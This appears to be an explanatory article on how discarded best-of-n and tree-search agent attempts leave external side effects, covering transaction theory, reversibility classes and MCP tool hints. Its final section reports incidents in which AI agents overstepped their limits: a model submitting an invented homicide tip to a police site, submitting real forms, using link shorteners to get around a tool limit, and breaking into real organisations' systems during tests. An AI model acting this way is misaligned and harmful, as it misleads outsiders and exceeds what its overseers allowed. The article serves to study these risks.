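# Side effects of discarded attempts when parallel AI agents act on the outside world

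## Why best-of-n and tree search treat losing attempts as free

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better work out of an AI agent by running it n times on the same task and keeping only the best run. Suppose a traveller asks an agent to arrange a two-night trip, and the service runs four attempts at once. In each attempt, the agent chooses the same hotel, emails the front desk to ask about a late arrival, and puts a hold on a room. A second model compares the four itineraries and picks the third. The traveller gets one good plan, but the hotel has received four emails from the same guest and is holding four rooms, three of them for discarded plans.

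Researchers developed best-of-n on maths problems and programming exercises, where a losing attempt uses only computing time because the discarded answer is a page of text that nobody will read. Agents now also do tasks in which a losing attempt can affect the outside world, for example by booking a hotel room. Accounts of best-of-n seldom mention such effects, and most still count only the computing time.

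### Attempts and their outcomes

An agent here is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads the task, calls a tool (a web search, a mouse click, a shell command, a request to send an email), reads the result and calls the next one, until it stops. One complete run, from reading the task to stopping, is an attempt, which papers also call a "rollout", "trajectory" or "trial".

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of an attempt from its outcome. The transcript is the record of everything the model wrote and every tool call it made. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end. A flight-booking agent can finish its transcript by announcing that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Discarding an attempt always discards its transcript, but whether it also discards the outcome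 depends on which environment the attempt changed.

### Choosing one of n

The same agent will often fail at a task on one run and succeed on the next, so it helps to make several attempts. Best-of-n takes advantage of this, provided something can tell the good run from the bad ones. This selection step can use a test suite, a numerical score or a judge, which is another model that reads the attempts and picks one.

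Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, write the benefit of best-of-n as E[max(X₁, …, X_N)], the expected value of the highest score among N independent attempts. In their worked example, five runs score 2, 4, 5, 7 and 9. One run picked at random scores 5.4 on average, the better of two scores 7.1, and the best of all five scores 9. With a reliable scorer, they observe, "an extra sample can only raise the best score". This is because the formula takes a maximum, which has no term for the losing runs. That omission is harmless in their own experiments, where each agent works in its own sandbox (an isolated machine) on things like faster GPU code or formal proofs, and a losing run uses up only machine time.

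Running several attempts and keeping one raises scores enough to explain why people do it. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) tests this on GAIA, a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web and handling files. Sampling four times and keeping one answer raised the score from 55.76 to 63.03, while choosing among four options at every step raised it only to 58.79. *MolmoWeb* (2026) reports that making four attempts instead of one improved the score by more than 20 points on WebVoyager, whose tasks run on real websites. Model developers also use the method for their own benchmark results. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia ran three to five attempts per task and compared them in pairs in a tournament.

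### Searching a tree

Best-of-n forks the work once, at the start, while tree search forks it repeatedly, extending some branches and abandoning others. A branch is an attempt, or part of one, that starts from the same state as its siblings.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* (Koh, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) applied this to agents on websites. The program keeps a queue of page states it could continue from, with the most promising first. It takes the top one and has a model estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely that state is to lead to success. If the estimate passes a threshold, or the program has already scored 20 states, the search ends and the agent goes to the best state found. Otherwise the agent proposes up to five next actions, the program carries out every one, and the resulting pages join the queue. The program then backtracks to the state now at the top of the queue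 and repeats the process.

The program performs all five actions before it scores the pages they lead to, and it scores a page only if that page reaches the top of the queue. With a budget of 20 scored states, one search can perform as many as 95 actions and keep a path of only a few. On a hotel's booking page, two of the five candidates might be "hold the double" and "hold the twin", and the search would hold both rooms.

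Koh and colleagues tested tree search on self-hosted copies of shopping sites, forums and classifieds, where a mistaken order has no effect on the outside world. On one of the two benchmarks, it raised the success rate of an agent using GPT-4o from 18.9% to 26.4%. Their description of the method as "fully general", fit for any interactive environment, is too strong because the environment must also let the search return to earlier states, which is hard on real websites.

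Newer systems save the agent's environment as part of the search tree. *TreeFlex* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search built at Meta in which each node stores the agent's context and the state of its environment, which for programming tasks is a saved copy of the code repository. When the agent returns to an earlier node, the software restores the workspace as it was. This fully undoes the discarded attempt's changes as long as the agent has touched only the repository.

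### What disappears with a dropped branch

*Revisable by Design* (2026) splits an agent's state into two parts. The epistemic state is the context, beliefs and information the agent has accumulated, and software can always roll it back by truncating the context. The state of the world can be rolled back only for some actions. Tokens and elapsed time belong to neither part because they can never be recovered.

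Running agents in a virtual machine makes many more of their side effects reversible. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a thorough version of this. Before each decision, the system copies the machine's memory and disk, lets each candidate branch act in its own copy, and compares the results. It then runs only the first action of the winning branch on the main machine. Files, open windows and half-typed forms in the other copies disappear, but an email sent from one of them would remain sent. If the copies had been connected to a working mail server and the winning branch's first action had been to send an email, the recipient would have received it twice, once from the copy and once from the main machine.

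In the trip example, dropping attempts one, two and four deletes their transcripts, browser sessions and downloaded files. The emails and room holds are external effects, which are changes outside the state that the system can copy or reset. The external effects that remain after a branch is discarded are called its residue.

Papers often explicitly build in the assumption that discarded attempts leave no side effects. *DPEPO* (2026), for example, defines parallel exploration over K environments "sharing the same initial state". The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists the assumption as a limitation, because backtracking requires returning to an earlier state, which an agent cannot do after sending an email, executing a financial trade or giving a patient medication. The survey also classes web navigation as fully reversible, which holds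 for a benchmark's copy of an online shop but not for the real shop. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) criticizes most work on running more attempts per task for the same assumption, and points to company workspaces and cloud services that are hard to copy.

### Behavior Judge and its stated limits

*Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Tu and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the clearest statements of the assumption. The paper presents Behavior Judge, a strong best-of-n system first released in 2025 as Behavior Best-of-N. It runs up to ten attempts from one starting state, using computer-use agents, which operate a desktop through screenshots, clicks and typing.

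Selecting the best attempt is hard because most of the detail in a long desktop session is irrelevant. Behavior Judge therefore rewrites each attempt as a narrative. For each action, a model describes what changed between the screenshots taken before and after. The first screenshot marks where the pointer will land, and the second comes with an enlarged crop of the same spot, which helps catch cases where the agent treats a missed click on Save as successful. A judge model then compares all the narratives, along with each attempt's first and last screenshots, and picks the best attempt in a single multiple-choice question.

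On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, GPT-5 succeeded 62.6% of the time with a single attempt and 69.9% with one chosen from ten. Choosing from five attempts by GPT-5 and five by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the score to 72.6%, just above the human figure of 72.36%. Most of the gain comes from choosing well. The smaller GPT-5 Mini scored 49.8% with a single attempt. Choosing from ten attempts gave 50.4% with a rival judge that graded each one separately, and 60.2% with Behavior Judge. On the 159 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, Behavior Judge agreed with the benchmark's scripts 78.4% of the time. That figure rose to 92.8% after people checked the disagreements.

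A single agent has since beaten that record. *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried, 2026) cites 75.0% for GPT-5.4. But neither the procedure nor its limits depend on which model it runs.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs several independent attempts from the same initial state. Virtual machines make this possible in benchmarks and in many real deployments. On a user's live desktop, concurrent attempts can interfere with one another, and their side effects are hard to isolate. Even when each attempt has its own machine, attempts at tasks that use email, cloud storage or shopping carts can affect one another through the shared service. The researchers regard this as an infrastructure problem for the whole field and leave it to future work.

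Two details of the study make the gap wider than that passage suggests. The OSWorld score covers 361 of 369 tasks, leaving out, as is common, eight that needed Google Drive credentials. Those are the tasks in which ten attempts might have used the same outside account. The narratives also keep only changes relevant to the task, so an attempt that sent an unnecessary email on the way to a good result could look the same to the judge as one that didn't.

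M1-Parallel discards losing attempts even sooner. In *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) have several teams of agents race on GAIA's tasks, each team with its own web browser, file reader and programmer. In the faster of the system's two modes, all teams stop as soon as one gives an answer. Three teams finished 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast as one, and five teams up to 2.2 times as fast, while solving about as many tasks.

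Here the losing teams stop wherever they are in the task. On the easiest tasks, the fastest team answered in 125 seconds on average and the slowest took 301, so a losing team is often less than halfway through. When the task is a question about presidents' birthplaces, stopping early only leaves some web pages unread. A team arranging the trip could be stopped just after holding a room it had meant to release, leaving the hold in place.

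### Compute, residue and interference

A losing attempt can have three kinds of drawbacks, and the studies above measure only one, the compute it uses. Behavior Judge's attempts averaged $0.72 and about 15 minutes each, so ten attempts cost about $7 before any judging. Zhang and colleagues found that total spending on model calls across all teams by the end of a run was 1.7 to 1.8 times the single-team bill with three teams, and 2.2 to 2.6 times with five. Nobody disputes this expense, and people who call discarded attempts free mean free apart from compute.

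None of these totals include residue. The three surplus emails and three surplus holds cost the agent's operator almost nothing. The hotel bears the cost, and the traveller may too if the hotel charges for no-shows. Residue may go uncounted partly because the people who measure the cost of an attempt are the ones paying for the tokens.

Interference occurs when one attempt affects others that are still running. Li, Inan and colleagues give a simple example in which one branch deletes a record that was in the shared starting state, and every parallel branch that needs the record then finds it missing. Interference can also inflate results. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the git history (the log of past code changes) left by earlier attempts. In both cases, the attempts are no longer independent samples, so they violate the expected-maximum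 formula's assumption of independence.

A single action can both hurt another attempt's chances and leave a side effect behind. Suppose several attempts are trying to book a hotel with three rooms left, and the first three each place a hold on one. The fourth finds the hotel full, settles for somewhere worse, and loses the comparison. The three holds are still on the hotel's books after the judge has chosen. Giving each attempt its own virtual machine would not prevent this, because they would all still be booking from the same set of rooms.

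## What a losing branch can leave behind

### Two questions about an action

The room holds and the emails from the trip example are both residue, but they need different treatment. The traveller can release a hold with a click. Nobody can unsend an email, but the agent could easily have waited a few minutes before sending it. How to treat a branch's action therefore depends on whether someone can undo it afterwards and whether it can wait until selection is over.

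*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) sorts tool calls by these two questions. Atomix is software that sits between an agent and its tools and decides when each action becomes final. It can stage some actions, such as writes to local files, by recording them without carrying them out, then release or drop them later. It runs reversible actions, such as edits to a database record, at once and undoes them if the branch loses. Some actions are reversible only at a cost, such as a hotel reservation with a cancellation fee. Emails, money transfers and physical actions are irreversible, so Atomix holds them back too and gives the agent a stand-in reply, such as a notice that an email is queued.

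An irreversible action does no harm in a losing branch if it can wait until a winner is chosen. The worst case is an action that can be neither undone nor delayed.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Can it wait for selection? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the hotel | No | Yes, unless the agent needs the reply to continue | Can be staged; irreversible once sent |
| Push to a shared code repository | Yes, until others use the code | Yes, the changes can stay on the agent's machine | Can be staged; reversible for a while |
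| Purchase | Often, minus a fee | Sometimes, but the price or stock may change | Reversible at a cost, or irreversible |
| Thousands of requests to a website | No | Seldom, because the agent needs the answers | Irreversible |

The last row is easy to miss because each request only reads something. *Revisable by Design* classifies fetching a web page and querying a database as actions that never need rolling back, which is reasonable for one agent reading a few pages. But if four branches each fetch 500 pages from a small hotel-comparison site, the site serves 2,000 requests, 1,500 of them for plans nobody will use. Staging doesn't help, since the branches can't compare hotels without reading about them.

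### Gray's real actions

This way of sorting actions comes from the database researcher Jim Gray. A transaction is a group of actions that either all take effect, when the transaction commits, or leave nothing behind, when it aborts. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) divides the actions inside a transaction into three kinds. Unprotected actions, such as writing to a temporary file, need no undoing. Protected actions, such as changing a database record, are those the system can and must undo after an abort. Real actions, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, are those nobody can undo. In an interview with the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, Gray also gave the examples of drilling a hole in a piece of metal and firing a missile.

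Gray's rule was to defer real actions until the transaction commits and only write them in a log before then. On commit, the system performs the logged actions. Each action has a name, such as a sequence number, so that the system can discard duplicates if it crashes halfway and starts the log again. Many online services now offer similar protection through an idempotency key, a label sent with a request so that the service carries it out only once, even if the request is repeated. In best-of-n, the commit would come at selection, when the system would run the winner's log and delete the rest.

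Gray also described where this scheme breaks down, using the example of a travel agent who books flights, a car and a room for a customer, who then cancels the trip. The customer sees the trip as one transaction, but for the hotel the room booking was a complete transaction of its own, and the agent can't abort it after it has finished. The agent can only run a second transaction that cancels it, which Gray called a compensating transaction. Compensation is weaker than undoing because outsiders can see the original action before the second one cancels it. Gray suggested that if all else failed, the compensating transaction might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

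### Where the classes blur

People who ask the same two questions still disagree about the answers. *Revisable by Design* counts a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, while Mohammadi and colleagues count it as irreversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades actions from R0 (no effect) through R1 (restorable), R2 (compensable) and R3 (hard to recover) to R4 (irreversible). It puts any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can delete the stored message. Treating sent emails as irreversible seems right for discarded branches, because the hotel already has four emails and a correction for each losing branch would bring the total to seven.

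*Revisable by Design* covers users who change their minds while an agent is working. Its test is roughly whether a correction satisfies the user, leaving the world in a state acceptable under the new instructions. Waghmare and Sufi focus instead on what can be restored. Their standard for R1 has three conditions: the earlier state is fully recorded, the agent can write it back on its own, and no outside party has seen, received or acted on the change.

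By those conditions, a single action can change class within minutes. Git, the version-control system most programmers use, keeps the earlier state of a repository, and an agent with permission to push can usually push a reversal too, so a push is close to fully reversible at first. Once a customer has downloaded the new code, or an automatic build has put it on a public website, a reversal restores the repository but does not undo those effects. A push that contains a password may be irreversible from the start.

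### Anomalies in a history of effects

A class describes a single action, but many failures depend on the order of several actions, which branch took them, and what information the software had at the time. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) catalogues eight such patterns and calls them anomalies. The term comes from database research, where a list of forbidden patterns defines how well a database keeps concurrent transactions apart.

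They describe a run as a history with three kinds of entry. Some entries record what happened in the world, such as a payment going through. Others record whether the software observed a call succeed, observed it fail, or couldn't tell. The rest record whether each workflow or branch committed or aborted. Separating events from observations matters because a payment either happened or didn't, whatever the software knows about it.

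The catalogue covers crashes and retries as well as parallel branches. An abort in a crash means something went wrong, but best-of-n aborts n − 1 branches every time, including branches that did the job well. This makes five of the anomalies much more likely: residue, premature effects, contamination, conflicting effects and phantom compensation.

The other three anomalies come from calls that get no answer. Suppose an agent tries to pay an invoice and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. If it pays again, the supplier may receive the money twice (a duplicated effect). If it assumes the payment went through, the workflow may finish with the invoice unpaid (a missing effect). If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get back money it never paid (an orphaned compensation).

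Duplication here means retries of one operation. Four branches that each email the hotel once perform four separate operations, so the three surplus emails are residue in the catalogue's terms. This affects the remedy, because an idempotency key stops one branch from repeating its own request but doesn't stop four branches with different keys from each making one. If all the branches shared a key, the hotel would make one hold, every branch would treat it as its own, and the first losing branch to clean up would cancel the winner's room.

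Racing branches can leave calls unanswered. M1-Parallel, which stops every team as soon as one has an answer, can cut off a losing team after it has sent a booking request but before it gets a reply. The system then has to decide whether to cancel a booking that may not exist.

### Residue and premature effects

Residue is the simplest case. A branch aborts and its effects remain because no compensation exists, nobody ran it, or it fixed only part of the damage. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, but the total is €100 over budget, so the agent cancels the trip. The hotel accepts the cancellation, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller loses €900 even though every tool worked as intended.

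In that example the loss follows from a planning mistake, but best-of-n can cause a loss even when every branch plans well. If four branches each buy a non-refundable €900 ticket as part of a sound plan, the three losers leave €2,700 of unused tickets, and a better agent would lose the same amount. Mohammadi and colleagues list this problem first among the gaps in current agent frameworks, which recover from failures by retrying, restoring saved checkpoints or compensating. Even successful compensation can leave something behind, such as the hotel's cancellation fee.

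A premature effect is one that might not survive but takes place before its workflow has committed or aborted. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, a company sends a candidate an offer letter while approval for the job is still pending, and then rejects the hire.

When branches compete, every external effect before selection fits this pattern. Nobody knows which branch will win. If all n branches are equally likely to win, any given effect has a probability of (n − 1)/n of belonging to a loser, which is 75% with four branches and 90% with ten. A company that sends its offer letter before the last signature has far better odds, because it usually expects approval.

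Some premature effects turn out to be wanted because their branch wins. Trofimov and Novikov therefore forbid premature effects only in systems that guarantee what they call speculation safety, and allow them in systems that guarantee only to compensate afterwards. Services can also make early action less risky. Some offer a quote or a dry run, which shows the agent what an action would do without doing it. Others offer holds that expire. For example, a room hold that lapses after 24 hours limits the damage even if the losing branch never cancels it.

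Some tasks have no such option. An agent negotiating a price can't find out how the seller will react without making an offer. If four branches bargained with the same seller over the same car, the seller would receive four sets of offers in the buyer's name and could hold out for the highest.

### When a loser damages the winner

Residue harms outsiders or costs the user money but leaves the winning plan intact. Contamination damages the winning plan because a committed effect depends on an effect from a branch that doesn't survive. In Trofimov and Novikov's example, one branch reserves a meeting room, and a second branch sees the reservation and sends out invitations naming that room. When the second branch wins, the system aborts the first and releases its reservation, so the invitations send people to a room that nobody has booked.

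Databases have the same problem, called a dirty read, when one transaction reads a value that another has written but not committed, and the other then aborts. Gray's solution was to hide a transaction's changes from all others until it commits. A hotel's booking site has no reason to hide one branch's changes from the others, because they all use the same customer account. A hold made by one branch is immediately visible to the rest.

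Suppose branch one holds a double room through the traveller's account. Branch three opens the same account, assumes the traveller made the hold earlier, and only looks for trains. Its plan looks cheaper because it includes no room, so the judge picks it. The system then cancels branch one's hold, and the traveller arrives to find no room. If the system had left the hold in place, the traveller would have had somewhere to sleep. Before undoing what the losing branches did, a system must therefore check whether the winner relied on any of it. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that this requires a stable identity for each effect and a record of which branch observed it.

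Conflicting effects occur when two independent runs change the same thing, neither has seen the other's change, and the result depends on which change lands last. Trofimov and Novikov give the example of two coding agents that start from the same version of a shared file and publish incompatible updates. Sibling branches always start from the same state, so they risk such a conflict whenever two of them write to the same outside resource.

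Some pairs of changes commute, meaning they give the same result in either order. Adding €5 and adding €10 to a balance always gives the same total, but setting a price to €5 and setting it to €10 leaves whichever price was set last. Because commuting is a property of a pair of actions, a tool's maker can't state it for one action in isolation. Being able to undo a change doesn't prevent a conflict, but it lets someone repair the result.

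The repair can do harm of its own. Suppose a losing branch edited a shared document before the winner did. If the system undoes the loser's edit by restoring an older copy, it wipes out the winner's edit too. Waghmare and Sufi ran several small tests of this kind, with a later change by someone else in place of the winner's:

- In a text file, restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares both versions with the original, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one if they were in separate paragraphs. If both were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file alone.
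- In Git, the harness undid the agent's commit by stepping the history back one place. A colleague had added a commit in the meantime, so this removed the colleague's commit from the tip of the history and left the agent's.
- In a SQLite database, the agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table erased the row, even though the database then looked exactly as it had before the agent began.

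The researchers chose these cases by hand, and the later change was always complete before the undo started. The tests show that the problem exists, but not how common it is or what happens when two changes and an undo overlap. The SQLite case shows that a check comparing the state before and after can pass even when someone has lost work.

### Reactions that outlast the cleanup

In the last pattern, which Trofimov and Novikov call phantom compensation, the compensation succeeds but a consequence of the original action remains. For example, a company sends a supplier an offer, the supplier acts on it, and the company then withdraws the offer. The withdrawal is valid, but it doesn't reverse what the supplier has already done.

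The hotel with three rooms left is a case closer to best-of-n. Three branches each hold one room for ten minutes, so the front desk turns away a family who phone for a room during that time. The system then picks a winner and releases the other two holds. The hotel's records now look as if only one branch had run, even though the family is staying somewhere else because of the extra holds.

Contamination also involves reliance on a losing branch's action, but by a sibling branch, and the system can in principle track what its own branches read. It cannot detect that the family phoned. The only defence Trofimov and Novikov find is to control who can see an effect before it is final. This is one of four limits they identify on what a system can guarantee over tools it doesn't control.

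Their catalogue comes from reasoning about possible histories and uses invented examples. They don't estimate how often any of the patterns occurs, so evidence that such things happen has to come from recorded cases. They don't claim the list is complete, and it doesn't include the heavy load from the first table. They deliberately leave out some cases, including tools with the wrong label, such as one whose maker calls it reversible when it isn't.

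### What a tool's label can tell

To handle branches safely, a system has to determine which class a tool call belongs to before making it. An agent may use dozens of tools from different makers, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tools. A tool's maker runs or distributes a server that lists each tool's name, description and accepted inputs. Since March 2025, makers have also been able to attach four optional yes-or-no hints to each tool. A blog post by the protocol's maintainers (Model Context Protocol, 2026) pairs each hint with something the agent's software might do in response.

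| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed value if absent | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the request for confirmation |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something rather than only add | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties | True | Treat its output as untrusted |

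The default values are cautious. An unlabelled tool is assumed to change things, possibly destroy them, be unsafe to repeat and reach the outside world.

But no hint indicates whether someone can undo the action or whether it can wait. `destructiveHint` looks closest, but it separates destroying from adding, and the maintainers advise makers to set it to false for tools that only add. Sending an email only adds something, so the maker of an email tool can honestly mark it as non-destructive. A system that let every branch use non-destructive tools freely would then let every branch send its emails.

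Trofimov and Novikov compared the hints with what a system would need to rule out each of their eight anomalies. They found that the hints help with only one, duplication, and only partly. `idempotentHint` indicates whether repeating a call is safe but doesn't supply an idempotency key. The hints don't cover how to compensate for an action, whether a service can stage it, or who will see it.

To measure how much this matters, Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to convert the hints into their five classes, then compared the results with their own registry of tools. Of the 481 tools they could compare, the rule put 85 in a higher class than the registry did and 33 in a lower one. It could never produce "compensable", so it missed all 13 tools with that label. For 20 tools, the hints would have let an agent proceed where the registry called for approval.

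The registry is an unreliable reference. It was drafted with AI help, and when one author reviewed a sample, again with AI suggestions, his ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools. He rated most of the others higher. Some of the differences depended on whether to count the chance that an outsider notices a change. The hints do lose information, then, but the 118 tools also include an unknown number that different people would classify differently.

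### The census of 98,291 tools

Few tool makers attach a usable risk label. Trofimov and Novikov counted the hints on tools in the official MCP registry, using a snapshot from July 27, 2026 that listed 18,688 distinct servers. They excluded 9,454 servers that had no remote address, because they would have had to install and run them to learn what tools they offered. They asked each of the other 9,234 for its list of tools, without calling any. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291, and nearly all the rest failed to connect.

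At least one hint appears on 74.0% of the tools, and all four appear on 61.7%. Much of that comes from a single publisher, pipeworx-io, which runs 1,274 of the responding servers and supplies 44,227 of the tools (45.0%), all of which have all four hints. Without this publisher, 52.8% of tools have at least one hint and 30.3% have all four. Because so many labels come from one template, a hint is weak evidence that someone thought about that particular tool.

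`destructiveHint` is the only one of the four hints that concerns risk, and it is meaningful only for tools that change things. Only 12.9% of tools have it in a form that applies, and 3.1% are marked as destructive. Excluding the dominant publisher barely changes these figures, to 11.7% and 3.2%.

Many of the other 87% don't need a warning about destruction, because more than half of all tools set `destructiveHint` but are also marked read-only, meaning they change nothing. The tools missing a label they need are among the 34.2% that leave the hint out. A system that follows the cautious defaults must treat those tools as potentially destructive unless they are marked read-only, so it may bar branches from looking at a calendar. If it ignores the defaults, it has no information about those tools.

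The servers that people install on their own machines, which the census left out, seem to be labelled less often. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 of them at random, all from one package system, and tried once to start each. The 195 that worked had 2,766 tools, of which 58.8% had no hints, against 26.0% in the census, or 47.2% in the census without pipeworx-io. 72 servers had hints on every tool, 122 had them on none, and no server had them on only some.

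### Why a hint is not a guarantee

Nothing checks a hint against what the tool does. The maintainers point out that a server can declare a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway, and the protocol requires the agent's software to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, the reference page for one of the project's programming libraries, tells programmers never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from an untrusted server. So the hints help only someone who already has another reason to trust the server. In the blog post, the maintainers distinguish a hint, which can inform a decision, from a contract, which something enforces. They argue that anything that must be true should be enforced by a mechanism such as a sandbox or an access rule.

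Most programs make little use of the hints anyway. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to trace the source code of 41 open-source programs that call MCP tools, including coding assistants, chat applications and toolkits for building agents, to find what makes each program stop and ask the user before a call. OpenAI's Codex CLI, in its default setup, decides from the hints, and another program leaves the decision to a language model. In the other 39, marking a tool as destructive changed nothing, because the program either asked anyway or never asked. The study covers human approval, not parallel branches, but a developer who builds best-of-n on one of these programs would have to add any handling of the hints.

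Even an honest and careful toolmaker can't always give one right answer about whether a tool's effects are reversible. Waghmare and Sufi tested what happens to unsent text when an agent closes a browser tab and then reopens it. Text in a plain box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. Whether closing a tab was reversible thus depended on the browser and on how the web page had been built.

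For this reason, Atomix doesn't rely on the hints. Instead, a developer writes a short adapter for each tool, which specifies the class of its effects and any action that compensates for them. Atomix can reliably hold back irreversible actions only if the adapters label them correctly, and Mohammadi and colleagues list correct labels among the assumptions behind their guarantees.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project is considering ways to describe individual calls. Its *Tool Annotations Charter*, written in April 2026 for a group that reviews the hints, lists a draft proposal for checks before a call and leaves open whether hints should be able to vary from one call to the next. Hints that vary could distinguish a database query that reads from one that deletes, even though both go through the same tool. They would do less for agents that work a desktop by mouse and keyboard, like those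 in Behavior Judge, because scrolling down a hotel's page and paying for the room can both be clicks that differ only in the position of the pointer.

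## Recorded cases of agent runs affecting outsiders

In 2026 Anthropic, the UK government's AI testers and a group of independent researchers documented cases in which agents changed things on other people's websites and servers. The agents were doing tests or training tasks, and none of the runs was part of a best-of-n product. But the people who ran them assumed that a run's consequences end when the run does, and best-of-n depends on the same assumption.

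Evaluations also resemble best-of-n in their number of runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions evaluations that consist of hundreds or even thousands of runs. In best-of-n the user wants one of the bookings, but testers keep only the score, so everything an evaluation run changes outside its own machine is an unwanted side effect.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

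Late on July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed the case in October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026).

The model was assigned to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as recalling "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page had no description of a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

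Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms in general, and submitting a tip isn't destructive because it only adds a record. MCP's `destructiveHint` has the same gap.

The tip had gone to spam, and no investigator received it. This was luck on Anthropic's part, since the company didn't discover the submission until September 28, 72 days after the run. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them, on October 7 according to the police and October 8 according to Anthropic. They then searched the website's records and found the tip. In a statement, the department called the delay "unacceptable".

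Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone, which is plausible given the task. But Claude's intent would have made no difference to a detective who read the tip. The department objected to an AI system presenting fabricated information as if it came from someone who knew about a homicide.

### Runs that could not finish the task as given

The police tip falls into one of four categories in Anthropic's October report. The other three are running commands on an outside server through a software flaw, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around a limit in one of Claude's tools. Anthropic judges that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and says that, as far as it knows, none involved customer data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic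 notified each agency and briefed the White House.

Other cases besides the police tip also involved forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, mentions a model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped just before submitting them. Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한 모델 행동 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's report, describes a model that went to a real form after a practice form failed to open.

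Park lists OSWorld, the benchmark used for Behavior Judge, among the places where Anthropic saw agents submit forms on other people's websites. Wiping an attempt's virtual machine doesn't withdraw those forms.

Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. If that explanation is right, the side effects of best-of-n runs would be concentrated in the losing attempts, because an attempt that can't finish the task in the normal way will probably lose the selection and is also the most likely to try something unusual before that.

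Nobody can check this against Anthropic's report. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic investigated itself and did not give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts it reviewed, or the share of runs in which the behaviours appeared.

### Intrusions during security tests

Anthropic began its review in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had, during an internal evaluation, breached parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic started with its cybersecurity tests, in which a model attacks a practice system. It scanned about 141,000 transcripts of runs that might have had internet access and found three cases in which Claude got into real organisations' systems without authorisation.

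In August, a fourth intrusion turned up in transcripts that the scan had missed. It dated from January, so the developer had not known of it for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces all four cases to tests from one outside partner. Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The testers therefore believed that the runs were sealed off, and they could not have learned otherwise from the scores.

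Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four intrusions and nothing else as serious, which is fairly reassuring about the worst cases. But Anthropic found most of the milder cases in the October report only when it went on to look for them.

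The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, deliberately allowed internet access in a test where Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

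Nine in 43 is about one run in five, so a batch of ten would contain about two such runs on average. The figure comes from a single hacking task, with the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards switched off, so it shouldn't be applied to tasks such as booking hotels. Unlike most of the other cases, though, this one includes both the number of affected runs and the total number of runs. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests.

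### What Anthropic paused and changed

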